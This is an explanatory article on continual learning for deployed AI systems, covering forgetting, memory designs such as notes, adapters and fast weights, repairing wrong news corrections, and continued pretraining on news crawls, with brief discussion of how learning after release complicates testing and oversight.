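# Continual learning from live video and news in deployed AI systems, and what it means for safety

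## From a frozen model to one that learns after release

Continual learning is a machine-learning system's ability to keep learning from data that arrives over time without losing what it learned before. People learn this way all their lives, but the models behind today's AI assistants mostly do not. A developer trains a model on a fixed collection of data, releases it, and leaves it unchanged until a newer model replaces it some months later. Researchers have known for more than 35 years why this is hard to change, but the problem became central to debate about AI only in 2025 and 2026, when several prominent people began to call it the main gap between AI models and human workers.

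A system that learned while in use would draw on a stream, meaning data in its natural order, such as the frames from a camera, the articles from a news agency, or the messages that users send. An assistant could learn about this morning's events or adapt to the workshop where someone has set it up. But developers test one fixed model before release and choose its training data, and both safeguards are hard to apply to a model that learns from whatever comes in next.

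### Train, freeze, test, release

A language model is a neural network: in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, the weights, which determine what output follows from a given input. At the start the weights are random. Training feeds the network a piece of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that makes the error smaller. The rule for that shift is gradient descent:

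w ← w − η∇L

Here w stands for the weights, and L is the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are on the examples at hand. The gradient ∇L is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The learning rate η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step, and the arrow means "replace the old value with". The minus sign moves the weights toward lower loss, because the gradient points in the direction that raises it. Training repeats this step an enormous number of times.

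Developers pretrain a large model on huge quantities of text, fine-tune it on example answers, and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own answers and shifts its weights towards those that score well. They then save a copy of the weights (a checkpoint), freeze it, run benchmarks and adversarial tests on it, and release it. Because the weights are frozen, telling a model during a chat that it did a good job has no effect on them, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a journalist's account of the problem, points out. The article describes this as fortunate for now, since malicious users could otherwise push a model into racism by praising the wrong answers.

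When a deployed model becomes outdated, its developer retrains it. Kanan, Mundt and colleagues describe retraining from scratch as the prevailing approach, but an unsustainable one, in *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, their summary of an October 2025 seminar of 23 specialists. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that deployed models learn "essentially nothing", and that the industry has outsourced learning to the human experts who collect the data and rebuild the model.

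Frozen weights do help keep a model's behavior consistent, though. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* quotes Gabe Goodhart, an IBM architect, on why companies keep weights static: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." A model that kept learning could come to behave differently for different users, which he sees as a problem for security and consistency. Many techniques in alignment research, the effort to make models behave as intended, also assume a single static base model, according to the keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025).

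### Why the data must be shuffled

Training looks for weights that make the average loss small over a fixed distribution of examples, D. Dupoux and colleagues write this average as 𝔼 over x ∼ D, where x is an example drawn from D. No computer can calculate the gradient over all of D at every step, so training estimates it from a small batch of examples. This works if the examples are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same source. Developers approximate this by shuffling the data. One batch may contain too much text about cooking and the next too much case law, but the errors cancel over many steps.

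A stream breaks both halves of the assumption. Successive examples are not independent. A camera recording a kitchen at 30 frames a second produces 30 nearly identical pictures each second, and an hour of training on them pushes the weights in much the same direction about a hundred thousand times, with no examples from other settings to counteract this. The source also changes over time. News in the week of an election is a different mixture from news in August, and some of what was true in August is no longer true. Dupoux and colleagues add that real-life data has a heavy tail, so there are always unseen cases, and conclude that a bigger training set cannot by itself close the gap between training and use.

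Forgetting, discussed next, is the best-known result of training on a stream, but such training may also impair learning in another way. Kanan and colleagues summarise preliminary results, which Timm Hess presented at the October 2025 seminar, suggesting that a model trained on data piece by piece ends up worse than one trained on all of it together, even apart from any forgetting. If these results hold up, preventing forgetting would not fully close the gap between the two models.

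### Forgetting and loss of plasticity in a one-weight model

Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data. Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, note that many techniques reduce it, but that theoretical understanding of when and why it occurs has lagged behind. The basic mechanism is still simple enough to work through by hand.

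A simple example is a model with one weight, ŷ = w·x, where x is the input and ŷ the output. The loss is the squared error (ŷ − y)², where y is the correct answer. The input 1 should give 2 in task A and −2 in task B. For this input, the gradient is 2(w − y), so with a learning rate of 0.25 each step moves the weight halfway to the correct answer. Starting from w = 0, the model trains for ten steps on A and then ten on B.

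| Moment | w | Squared error on A | Squared error on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| After 10 steps on A | 1.998 | 0.000004 | 15.98 |
| After 1 step on B | −0.001 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| After 10 steps on B | −1.996 | 15.97 | 0.00002 |

A single training step on B undoes all the improvement from ten steps on A, and by the end the model is four times as bad at A as it was before any training.

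No single weight could satisfy both tasks in the example, so learning one meant overwriting the other. For news, overwriting is sometimes desirable, since the old answer to "who is the prime minister?" should go when a new one takes office. But a model can also forget a task when its weights could have satisfied both. Let ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, let task A require that the input (1, 0) give 2, and let task B require that (1, 1) give −2. The weights (2, −4) solve both. Training on A from zero arrives at (2, 0). Training on B from there lowers both weights equally, because both inputs are 1, and stops at (0, −2), which solves B but brings the squared error on A back up to 4. Small steps that alternated between the two tasks would have reached (2, −4). Training on B alone misses this solution because the loss on B doesn't include the error on A. Shuffling adds that error to the training objective by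 bringing A back every few steps.

Loss of plasticity is the opposite problem, in which earlier training leaves the network less able to learn anything new. The one-weight model can also show an extreme case of this. Most networks pass their sums through a simple nonlinear function, and a common choice outputs zero for every negative number. With that function, the model becomes ŷ = max(0, w·x). After task A the weight is 1.998, and the first step on B takes it to −0.001, as before. The output is now zero and a small change in w doesn't change it, so the gradient is also zero. If task A returns, the error is 4, but the weight never moves again. In a real network, some units may stop learning in this way while others continue, and the ability to learn declines gradually.

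Sources disagree about how much these two problems affect large models. Transformer says catastrophic forgetting is as inevitable in modern language models as it was in early toy models, and mentions some evidence that it gets worse with size. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues nearly the opposite. Developers already train language models in stages on very different data, and the essay reasons that the products would not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the previous one. It cites findings that wider and pretrained networks forget less, and that much of the knowledge that seems lost remains in a network's inner layers and can be recovered by retraining only the output layer. It also reports that standard measures such as weight decay, which keeps weights small, substantially reduce the loss of plasticity. Some researchers suspect that abrupt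 switches between artificial tasks cause much of this loss. If so, a smoothly changing stream might do less harm than laboratory tests suggest.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, goes further in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". His proposed cure builds on his group's continual backpropagation, an algorithm better known as a remedy for lost plasticity, so the claim needs a demonstration on a large model before it is very convincing. Kanan and colleagues are more cautious. They say that scale and pretraining do change the balance between stability and plasticity, but that only systematic studies can establish when scale is enough. The argument from training pipelines is good, but it covers a handful of stages that engineers designed and checked, and a stream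 that runs for years without anyone choosing its contents is a harder test.

### Three levels of continual learning

So far "learning" has meant a change in the weights. Much recent writing uses the term more broadly, which causes a good deal of confusion. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues sort the kinds of learning into three levels by where the adaptation takes place.

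At the first level, learning takes place in the model's input during one session. The conversation so far and any documents or images sit in the context window, the material the model can process at once, and each answer depends on all of it. A user who corrects a draft in the second message gets better drafts in the third, but the effect disappears when the session ends.

The second level adds an external store that lasts from one session to the next. The system saves notes, files or records there and later fetches the relevant ones into the context window, but the model's weights still do not change. At the third level, experience after release changes the weights, and the change persists in every later session that uses them. Systems can combine all three levels, and the next section describes the designs for each.

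Pacchiardi and colleagues place retrieval, the fetching of documents to answer a question, at the second level. That fits a store that the system itself adds to. It fits ordinary web search less well, because the assistant only reads pages that other people wrote and keeps nothing unless it also saves a note. Even if the search engine has yesterday's news, the model learns nothing by consulting it and will need to run the same search to answer the same question tomorrow.

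The levels also differ in how to undo a mistake. A bad lesson at the first level disappears when the session ends. Someone can find and delete a bad note at the second level if it is in readable text. No one can point to where a bad change to the weights is, and the dependable way to remove it is to go back to an earlier checkpoint, which also discards the good lessons learned since then.

### What assistants do with today's news and a live camera

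The accounts of 2026 agree about the big general-purpose assistants: they adapt at the first two levels and not, as a rule, at the third. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe session input and memory features as in wide use, and the modification of weights after release as still under research. Transformer is more specific. When ChatGPT or Gemini answers a question about current events by searching the web, that is retrieval. When Claude seems to remember a user, it is consulting a separate database of stored chat information, much as it would consult an attached file. The article compares this to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form memories and checks his tattoos instead.

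These descriptions come from outside researchers and a journalist, not from technical disclosures by OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Goodhart made the only statement on static weights from inside a company, and he was speaking about the industry in general.

If the weights of an assistant with a live camera are frozen, we can infer that video influences it only as input. The frames, or some compressed version of them, enter the context window beside the user's words, and the model answers from what is there. The assistant can say where someone left a pair of glasses only if the relevant frames are still in the window or a note about them is in its memory. Space is a serious constraint because video fills a context window far faster than text does. According to Transformer, several models now accept between one and two million tokens (word fragments, in the case of text), and two million tokens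 is roughly 25 novels. A day of continuous video would need drastic compression to fit.

A company can still save conversations or recordings and train its next model on them. This is offline training, in which people choose the data and test the resulting model. A few narrower products fall between offline and continual learning, since their makers retrain them on users' reactions as often as every few hours.

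### Is this the missing ability?

The best-known case that it is comes from the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in the essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do any mental task people can). Patel had spent over a hundred hours building small tools to edit transcripts, pick out clips and draft essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these jobs, but it bothered him more that they stayed at five. He called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". On his account, people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and collect small improvements, and a user can bring that about in a model only by rewriting its instructions. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, sending the student away at the first mistake, and handing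 improved written notes to the next one.

Patel conceded that models do improve within a session. After he had rewritten a few of its paragraphs, a model would start to suggest good ones, but it lost that understanding when the session ended. Summarizing the session did not reliably preserve what the model had learned. The coding tool Claude Code would sometimes reverse an improvement he had worked hard for, because the summary of the earlier session had left out the reason for it. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person does in any white-collar work.

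Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him some months later, according to Transformer, though with a slightly different emphasis. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". His complaint is about how much a model learns from each example, which frequent updates would not fix. A model that needs a thousand corrections to learn a preference will not learn it from one editor in six months, however often its weights change.

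People at Anthropic were more optimistic. In August 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had some evidence that continual learning was "another of those problems that is not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that in 2026 "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way". Transformer's report of these remarks doesn't include evidence for either.

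By late 2026, no leading developer appears to have announced a general assistant that updates its weights safely and usefully from ordinary use. On a strict reading, the prediction has therefore not come true so far, though the year is not quite over and the lack of an announcement is weak evidence about what goes on inside the laboratories. Douglas has more of a case on a looser reading that counts long sessions and good notes. Patel had expected something like this in December 2025, when he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that laboratories would probably release something in 2026 under the name of continual learning, that it would be real progress, and that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. An agreed test would help, but the existing ones are poor. In a talk written up by AI Engineer (2026), Asawa pointed out that recalling a fact does not show learning that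 improves later performance, and that frontier models have been trained on so much that truly new tasks are hard to find.

Other critics of Patel doubt that continual learning is needed at all. Transformer quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who calls it the ultimate "nerd snipe", a puzzle more absorbing than useful, and expects scaling alone to produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning. One reader, commenting on Patel's essay, argues that most useful tasks are held back by something else, such as weak judgement over long jobs. The same reader considers the difference from human learning one of degree, because models are worse at checking their own work and learn less from each example, but are improving at both. Another reader, who worked on the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, gave even odds on the end of 2028, expecting AI systems to be speeding up AI research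 by then.

Patel set out the strongest version of the opposing view himself, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. New employees may need six months to become useful, but if six months of experience fits into a context window, a model can learn the job without changing its weights. Training is wasteful, but a company pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Patel answers that the store of intermediate results a model keeps for its context cannot grow forever as it learns from more and more users. Moving lessons into the weights compresses them, and he thinks such compression is what lets people generalise. He also estimates that 30 to 50 per cent of a laboratory's computing goes to serving users, and none of that work currently improves the model, even though its real mistakes appear only in use. His point about this waste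 is persuasive, but his point about compression rests on an analogy with human memory, and an experiment would settle it better.

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* falls between the two camps. It suggests that the remaining gap has less to do with forgetting than with cumulative learning, where each thing learned makes the next one easier, as when a mathematician learns a hundredth concept faster than the first. Current models are weakest at this kind of learning. But the essay warns that continual learning is not obviously necessary for any particular goal, because a model may still produce new results in a field that it learns less efficiently than a mathematician would.

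Dupoux, LeCun and Malik are the most radical of the group, since they think neither longer inputs nor more frequent retraining would be enough. They want autonomous learning to be a core capability from the start, and they propose an architecture with three parts. System A learns by observation, for instance by predicting what comes next in a video. System B learns by acting and observing the results. The two compensate for each other's weaknesses, since A handles large amounts of data well but has trouble distinguishing cause from correlation, while B can discover cause and effect but needs many attempts. A controller, System M, uses internal signals to select which system to use and what data to learn from. To obtain a good controller, they suggest imitating evolution, which would mean optimising System M over millions of simulated lifetimes, according to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems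 don’t learn on their own*.

The paper is a roadmap and reports no working system of this kind, so it is better evidence of what its authors think is missing than of how to supply it. Its proposed System M would automatically filter the data and choose the training recipe, jobs that engineers now do by hand. This matters to the wider dispute because doing those jobs also gives people a chance to notice that something has gone wrong.

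## Where a system can keep what it learns

Anyone building a system that learns from a stream must first decide whether to keep new information in the model's input, in a store outside the model, in a small trainable part of the network, or in the weights as a whole. The choice largely determines how soon the system can use the information, how long it lasts, and whether anyone can find it again to check or delete it.

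### The model's input

Writing to the input means adding text, or video frames converted into tokens, to the context window. Reading is the job of attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer (the standard design for language models) relates each token to the earlier ones. For every token the network computes three lists of numbers: a key k, a value v and a query q. The keys and values stay in a cache. When a new token arrives, the network compares its query with every stored key and averages the values accordingly:

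y = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, with aᵢ proportional to exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

Here d is the length of the lists, and the shares aᵢ add up to 1. A key that resembles the query gets a large share, so a question about an election draws mainly on the tokens about that election.

Attention keeps every token without compressing it, so recall is accurate but takes a lot of computation. The model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the input length roughly quadruples the work. Samuel Knoche estimates in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* that a window of 128,000 tokens holds about a 300-page book. The system can use anything in the window immediately, and a person can read it. Deleting a passage removes its influence on later answers, as long as the system also recomputes the cache and no later text in the window repeats the passage.

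The line between input and weights is less sharp than it looks. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that a Transformer block can treat its context as an implicit change to the weights of the next layer. The idea takes one line of algebra. Suppose the context changes the vector that attention passes on from a to a′, and the next layer multiplies this vector by a matrix W. The result, Wa′, is what the layer would have produced without the context if W had changed by

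ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ/‖a‖²

because (W + ΔW)a = Wa′. A prompt can therefore have the same effect as a small edit to the weights. But the saved weights never move, and the effect ends when the context does.

### An external memory

The records in an external memory may be notes, news articles or descriptions of camera footage, and a new record is usable within seconds. The system often finds relevant records by turning the question and each record into a list of numbers, then choosing the records whose lists are closest to the question's. A disk can hold practically any amount of text, but a record affects the answer only if the search finds it and the model's context window has room for it.

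HunterJay's *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how an assistant could learn a job this way. After each task, the model writes a few short notes that stay in its context window permanently, such as the fact that a company prefers German. It also writes long documentation, which stays on disk until needed. HunterJay uses made-up numbers to show how much room there is for notes. A task might need 500,000 tokens of a one-million-token window, leaving 500,000 for notes. Ten tasks a day at 1,000 tokens of notes each would fill that space in 50 days. At a tenth of that rate, it would take more than a year. HunterJay expects a new model to arrive before the space runs out, inherit the notes and compress them.

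Writing good notes is the harder problem, because the model has to work out what information a fresh copy of itself would lack and predict how that copy will respond to the note. Early versions of ChatGPT's memory saved many irrelevant details, and HunterJay finds that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, still brings up its notes when they are irrelevant. HunterJay proposes using reinforcement learning to fix this. One copy of the model would do a task and write notes, and a second copy would use them on another task. The reward would depend on how well both copies do, minus a penalty for length. About a tenth of the second tasks would be unrelated to the first, to teach the model when to ignore its notes. HunterJay hasn't tested this, and concedes that it might lead models to write dense notes that people struggle to read.

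The main safety advantage of storing what a system learns as text is that text is readable. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that a filter can check what the system retained as well as what it saw. If the system starts to behave badly, its operator can remove the memories and return it to the behavior that the developer tested. But text files are easy to copy, so undesirable instructions could spread from one system to another without anyone stealing the weights.

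### Adapters and sparse memory layers

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while the original ones stay frozen. In the most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a layer uses W + BA in place of its original weight matrix W, where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the adapter for that layer contains 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 per cent as many. The developer stores new information by running gradient descent on A and B alone, and the system can use it without a search because the adapter takes part in every calculation.

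The adapter's width of eight limits how much it can change the layer, and a wider adapter can change it more. Training an adapter usually takes minutes or hours, but there may be a faster way. A comment under Steven Byrnes's *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* describes Doc-to-LoRA, a method Sakana AI published in February 2026. It uses a second network, trained in advance, that takes in a document and directly produces an adapter for it, in effect approximating the result of thousands of training steps.

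No one can read an adapter as a list of facts. An operator can easily restore the exact original model by unloading the adapter, but this removes everything stored in it. Removing single items requires many small adapters and a record of what went into each. Even a small adapter can change behavior a lot, so its size doesn't guarantee that the model stays close to the version that passed its tests.

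A sparse memory layer spreads new information less widely. It contains a large table of trainable slots, perhaps a million, and each token activates only a few of them. If training changes only the slots that respond strongly to the new material, most of the old contents stay the same. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *The Continual Learning Problem* cites a performance drop of 11 per cent after training such a layer, against 71 per cent with LoRA. These figures are second-hand, but a smaller drop makes sense because training can't overwrite slots it doesn't change.

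Companies routinely serve adapters that were trained offline and checked. Automatically training an adapter on live use falls under the third level described by Pacchiardi and colleagues, which is still at the research stage.

### Weights that change while the model runs

Some experimental designs learn without a separate training run. They contain a small network whose weights, called fast weights, change with every chunk of input the model reads, while the rest of the model stays frozen. In the simplest version, a test-time training layer, the fast weights take an ordinary gradient-descent step on each new token. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025), from Google Research, adds two features to this design.

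In Titans the small network, M, learns to associate keys with values. For each token x, the model computes a key k and a value v, and the loss is the squared distance between what M returns for the key and the correct value:

ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖²

The gradient of this loss serves as a measure of surprise, since it is large when M's answer is far off. The update is then

S_t = η_t S_{t−1} − θ_t ∇ℓ

M_t = (1 − α_t) M_{t−1} + S_t

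The learning rate θ sets how strongly the current surprise counts. The term η S_{t−1} carries over part of the previous step, so the tokens just after a surprising one also affect the memory. The gate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old memory fades. θ, η and α all depend on the token, and the network learned how to set them during its original training. To read the memory, the model computes a query from the current input and runs M on it without updating M.

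A memory consisting of one number shows the effect. Let M start at 0, let the token's key be 1 and its value 2, and set θ = 0.25, η = 0.5 and α = 0. The gradient is 2(M − 2), or −4 at the start, so the first step takes M to 1. A second identical token adds 0.5 from the gradient and 0.5 from the carried-over surprise, which brings M to 2, the correct value. Without the carry-over, M would have reached only 1.5. A third identical token would push M past the target to 2.5, so the network has to learn to lower η once a surprise is over. Forgetting can also be fast. With α fixed at 0.01, less than 1 per cent of an association would survive 500 tokens that did not refresh it.

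Behrouz and colleagues trained Titans models with up to 760 million weights, very small by current standards. At the largest size, the best variants averaged 52.5 per cent on a set of language and common-sense tests, against 48.6 for an ordinary Transformer and 51.4 for the best rival hybrid. The gap was much wider on a test of finding one fact in 16,000 tokens of distracting text, although the models were trained on inputs of only 4,000. On the version where rivals did worst, one Titans variant scored 95.2 per cent, while three other designs with a fixed-size memory, including test-time training layers, scored zero. Removing the forgetting gate cut the memory module's long-context accuracy from 92.7 to 85.6 per cent.

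These results need outside confirmation. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, reports that the original was difficult to reproduce because it came without code and left several design choices unclear. The tests also measure only recall within one long input, not learning from one week to the next. *ATLAS* (2025), a paper on a related design, describes the process as "test time memorization" rather than "test time training" because usually nothing the model learned carries over to a new context once the operator clears the memory.

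NVIDIA describes another variant, TTT-E2E, in which the model compresses what it reads into its weights by predicting the next token, as in pretraining. An operator could in principle save the fast weights of either design at the end of a session and reload them the next day. But the saved weights would be as unreadable as an adapter, and the only sure way to delete one item would be to restore a copy from before it arrived.

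Google's *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) generalises the idea to more than two speeds. According to the paper, attention in an ordinary Transformer adapts to every token, while the feedforward layers, which store much of the model's long-term knowledge, never change after training. The paper proposes filling the gap with a chain of blocks that update at different rates. One might change every few dozen tokens, another every few thousand, and another every few million. The fast blocks adapt quickly but soon lose what they learned, while the slow ones change little and keep it. The model can partly recover what a fast block forgot, because some of that knowledge may survive in a slower one.

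Their test model, Hope, combines such a chain with a module that learns its own update rule. The paper also introduces a form of gradient descent whose step depends on the current weights, to handle successive examples that are not independent, such as those in a stream. The experiments include learning a new language and answering questions about new documents, and Behrouz and colleagues call the results promising. They also recommend models that have no separate training and test phases. Such models would suit a stream well, but developers would lose the point at which they now test a finished model.

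Hope and Titans are research models, and neither paper reports a deployment. The term "Nested Learning" is also used for systems that lack the mechanism. *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026), for example, implements its version as two caches of earlier prompts and answers. In a benchmark of 310 prompts, 47.7 per cent matched a stored answer. Reusing answers saves computing, but no weights change, so the caches are an external memory.

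### All the weights

The last option is to continue training the whole network. The main obstacle is forgetting. Capacity is less of a problem, because pretraining put nearly everything the model knows into the same weights. Reading is again automatic, but no one can directly inspect what the network has learned. New information becomes usable only after a training run and, if the developer is careful, another round of tests.

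A small amount of raw text makes poor training material. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) let a model rewrite new information as training data and choose settings for the update, then trained the model on the result. In MIT News' *Teaching large language models to absorb new knowledge*, Zweiger compares this to making a study sheet and hopes the model will learn which length and variety of material work best. The approach can be used to update either an adapter or the full set of weights.

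A more drastic method changes the weights without training. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, had a 27-billion-weight model edit its own weights by writing code, and its best edit raised accuracy on 490 held-out maths questions from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. The model was responding to graded practice questions rather than learning from a stream, and each session started again from the original weights. The gains come from one model family, and The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) found no independent replication as of 26 November.

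### When a correction is itself wrong

Suppose a news agency reports on Monday night that Ruiz has won an election for mayor. On Tuesday it issues a correction saying Cole won, and the system stores the correction. On Wednesday the agency withdraws the correction because someone had mixed up two districts and Ruiz had in fact won.

| Where Tuesday's correction went | The repair on Wednesday | What the repair may miss or cost |
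|---|---|---|
| Model's input | Delete the correction from every open session, or add the withdrawal after it | With three conflicting reports in view, the model may still choose the wrong one |
| External memory | Edit or delete the note | Other notes and saved answers that repeat the error |
| Adapter | Unload it, or retrain it without the correction | Everything else that the adapter learned on Tuesday |
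| All the weights | Return to Monday's checkpoint and repeat the good updates, or train on the withdrawal | A new round of training and testing, and possibly traces of the error |

The note is the easiest to repair, but only if the system kept good records. If it replaced Monday's report with Tuesday's and Tuesday's turns out to be wrong, someone has to find Monday's again. A system that keeps both, each with its source and date, can mark Tuesday's as withdrawn. It also needs a way to find anything it produced from the wrong note, such as a draft letter to Mayor Cole.

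Fast weights, like those in Titans, don't store an erroneous claim as a separate entry that anyone could delete. A later withdrawal of the claim would probably produce a high surprise signal and so a large update, which might overwrite the error. Resetting the memory would certainly remove the error, but also everything else stored during the session.

When a system learns by updating all its weights, developers may prefer to train it on the withdrawal because that takes much less compute than going back to an earlier version. The model may then name Ruiz when someone asks who won, but still assume elsewhere that Cole's party runs the city. Testers would have to ask about the consequences of the result as well as the result itself. They would also have to check unrelated subjects, since the second update can cause forgetting just as the first could.

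### Are notes enough?

If text is much easier to repair than weights, a developer needs a good reason to put anything in the weights. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, offers one. He thinks a language model's real understanding has to be in its weights. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he imagines a model trained only on text from before linear algebra existed, with linear-algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that it could not answer tricky questions that go beyond the books.

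His reason is that concepts build on each other in order. Eigenvectors make no sense to someone who doesn't know matrix multiplication, and that makes no sense without matrices. A model with frozen weights has to work through this whole chain again for each token it produces. It has a fixed number of layers in which to do so, and an early layer cannot directly use what a late layer worked out at the previous token. A student with the same books would need weeks or months, but her brain would change as she read, and she would come to understand sentences that had been gibberish at the start.

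A commenter replies that a model's chain of reasoning can be much longer than its number of layers, because each word it writes is fed back into the first layer at the next step. A model might write a plain explanation of a matrix, keep a representation of it in its cache, and build the next concept on that. The cache would then serve the same purpose as updated weights. Byrnes answers that such notes are only more text, which the model has to read with the same frozen weights. The commenter concedes that current models are bad at this, but thinks reinforcement learning could teach them to write explanations that suit their own early layers.

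The reply shows that the number of layers is not an absolute limit, but it doesn't show that a model could write notes good enough to take advantage of this. Another commenter points out that each step squeezes a rich internal state into a single word. Byrnes also mentions that companies spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data, and that models tend to fail in unusual private codebases. Both observations fit his theory, but they also fit the simpler explanation that models are still poor at using long inputs. According to Byrnes, nobody has run the linear-algebra experiment. It would be expensive, because someone would have to filter out everything that depends on the subject and train a large model from scratch, but we would learn more from it than from further argument.

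HunterJay's case for notes distinguishes having the right information, which notes provide, from being more intelligent, which comes with each new generation of models. HunterJay argues that people need lasting changes in the brain partly because their working memory is tiny, and that a model whose context window holds several books may not need similar changes to its weights. If every customer had separate weights, the provider would also have to retrain them for each new model, and might lose the savings from processing many users' requests together. On this account, notes would fail only in a job that required several books' worth of information in context at once and kept adding to it faster than context windows grow.

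HunterJay's position looks stronger for news. An election result has a date and a source, and a model already has the concepts it needs to understand one. Byrnes's argument applies to work that requires new concepts, but his example of inventing a branch of mathematics is extreme, and most jobs don't require that. It is less clear which position fits live video. A written note can record that a machine broke down at noon, but it may not capture the slight change in movement that an experienced mechanic would have noticed beforehand. Saved clips would help, but they take up a lot of space.

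*Learning, Fast and Slow* tests a method that updates both a model's text prompt and its weights. The prompt is improved through written feedback and holds what is specific to a task, while the weights change more slowly. On reasoning tasks, this method needed as little as a third of the examples that reinforcement learning on the weights alone required. The models also stayed closer to the original, with up to 70 per cent less KL divergence, a measure of how far a model's output probabilities have moved, and they then learned the next task more easily. If this holds for news and video, a developer could keep most new information in text that people can read, and change the weights less often and by smaller amounts.

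## Updating a language model from the news

A single election result may be best stored in notes that the system can search. But a year of news changes thousands of connected facts, and a question can depend on several of them without naming any, so the system may not know what to search for. Developers therefore also try to update the model's weights. The standard method is continued pretraining, in which a finished language model is trained on new text with its original objective, predicting the next word.

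By 2021, researchers had shown that language models predict news and scientific articles less well the longer after training the articles appeared (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026). Later work found that accuracy on news questions falls faster beyond the knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing, and that the decline continues even when the model can retrieve articles. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel and colleagues tested continued pretraining as a remedy on six open models with one to eight billion weights: two OLMo2 models from the Allen Institute for AI, three Llama models from Meta and one Gemma 3 model from Google.

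### From web crawls to an updated assistant

The developer starts by collecting text from after the cutoff. Öncel and colleagues used FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly copies a large sample of the web. For the five models with a December 2023 cutoff, they used crawls from March 2024 to late June 2025. For Gemma, which has a later cutoff, the crawls started in mid-August 2024. These dates show when the pages were copied, so a page in the March 2024 crawl may be ten years old.

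Next, the pipeline for FineWeb, the larger collection behind FineWeb-Edu, removes duplicates within each crawl by comparing pages' five-word sequences and keeping one page from each near-identical group. It keeps pages that reappear from one crawl to the next, because removing them in a test left worse text, with more advertisements and incoherent keyword lists. As a result, only 30 to 40 per cent of the web addresses in the crawls that Öncel and colleagues used were new. Earlier crawls had already visited the rest, although the pages may have changed since.

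The developer then filters for quality. FineWeb-Edu scores pages by how much they would help someone learn a topic. Pages scoring at least 4 came to 6 billion tokens, and lowering the threshold to 3.5 gave 40 billion. The larger set made no difference to Gemma or the 8-billion-weight Llama, and it helped the smaller OLMo2 only slightly. Training on the smaller set seven times was no better than training on it once. The filter also affects which news is included because it favours explanatory pages over entertainment and commerce, so a guide to a new tax law is more likely to pass than last night's football scores.

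To prevent forgetting, the developer can add replay, meaning old or self-generated examples mixed into the new data. Öncel and colleagues added none deliberately, because the revisited pages already did much the same job. Without such an overlap, someone has to store old examples and decide when the model should see them again. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FOREVER*, base the timing on how far the weights have moved. At each training step they measure the distance

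Δ_t = ‖Θ_t − Θ_{t−1}‖

between the new weights Θ_t and the previous ones, and they call the total over the first 24 steps one "day". The model reviews stored examples on days 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and so on, much as a student spaces out revision. While the weights are changing fast, a stronger penalty also holds them near their values at the end of the previous task.

Feng and colleagues stored 2 per cent of the old examples and trained a 0.6-billion-weight model on 15 instruction tasks in turn. At the end, its scores on earlier tasks were an average of 2.9 points lower than just after it learned each one. The loss was 27.4 points with plain fine-tuning and 14.5 with replay at fixed intervals. An earlier method that also spaced out its reviews lost only 3.7 points, so the new way of measuring time probably adds little. Feng and colleagues did not test their method on news, which has no clean boundaries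 between tasks.

The learning rate needs more care than the amount of data. Öncel and colleagues tried nine rates on Gemma. Its score on news questions peaked at a rate of 0.00003 and then fell, while its average on general tests was highest at ten times that rate. They conclude that recalling facts and general ability need different rates. But much of the rise in the general average came from two tests. On one of them, a set of yes/no questions, the score rose from 0.38 to 0.62. These scores add up to 1, as they would if the model had switched from always giving one answer to always giving the other. The advice to use about 0.00003 for news also needs checking on each model. At nearly that rate, the smaller OLMo2 scored slightly worse on the news questions than before the update, but it improved at a rate of 0.000001.

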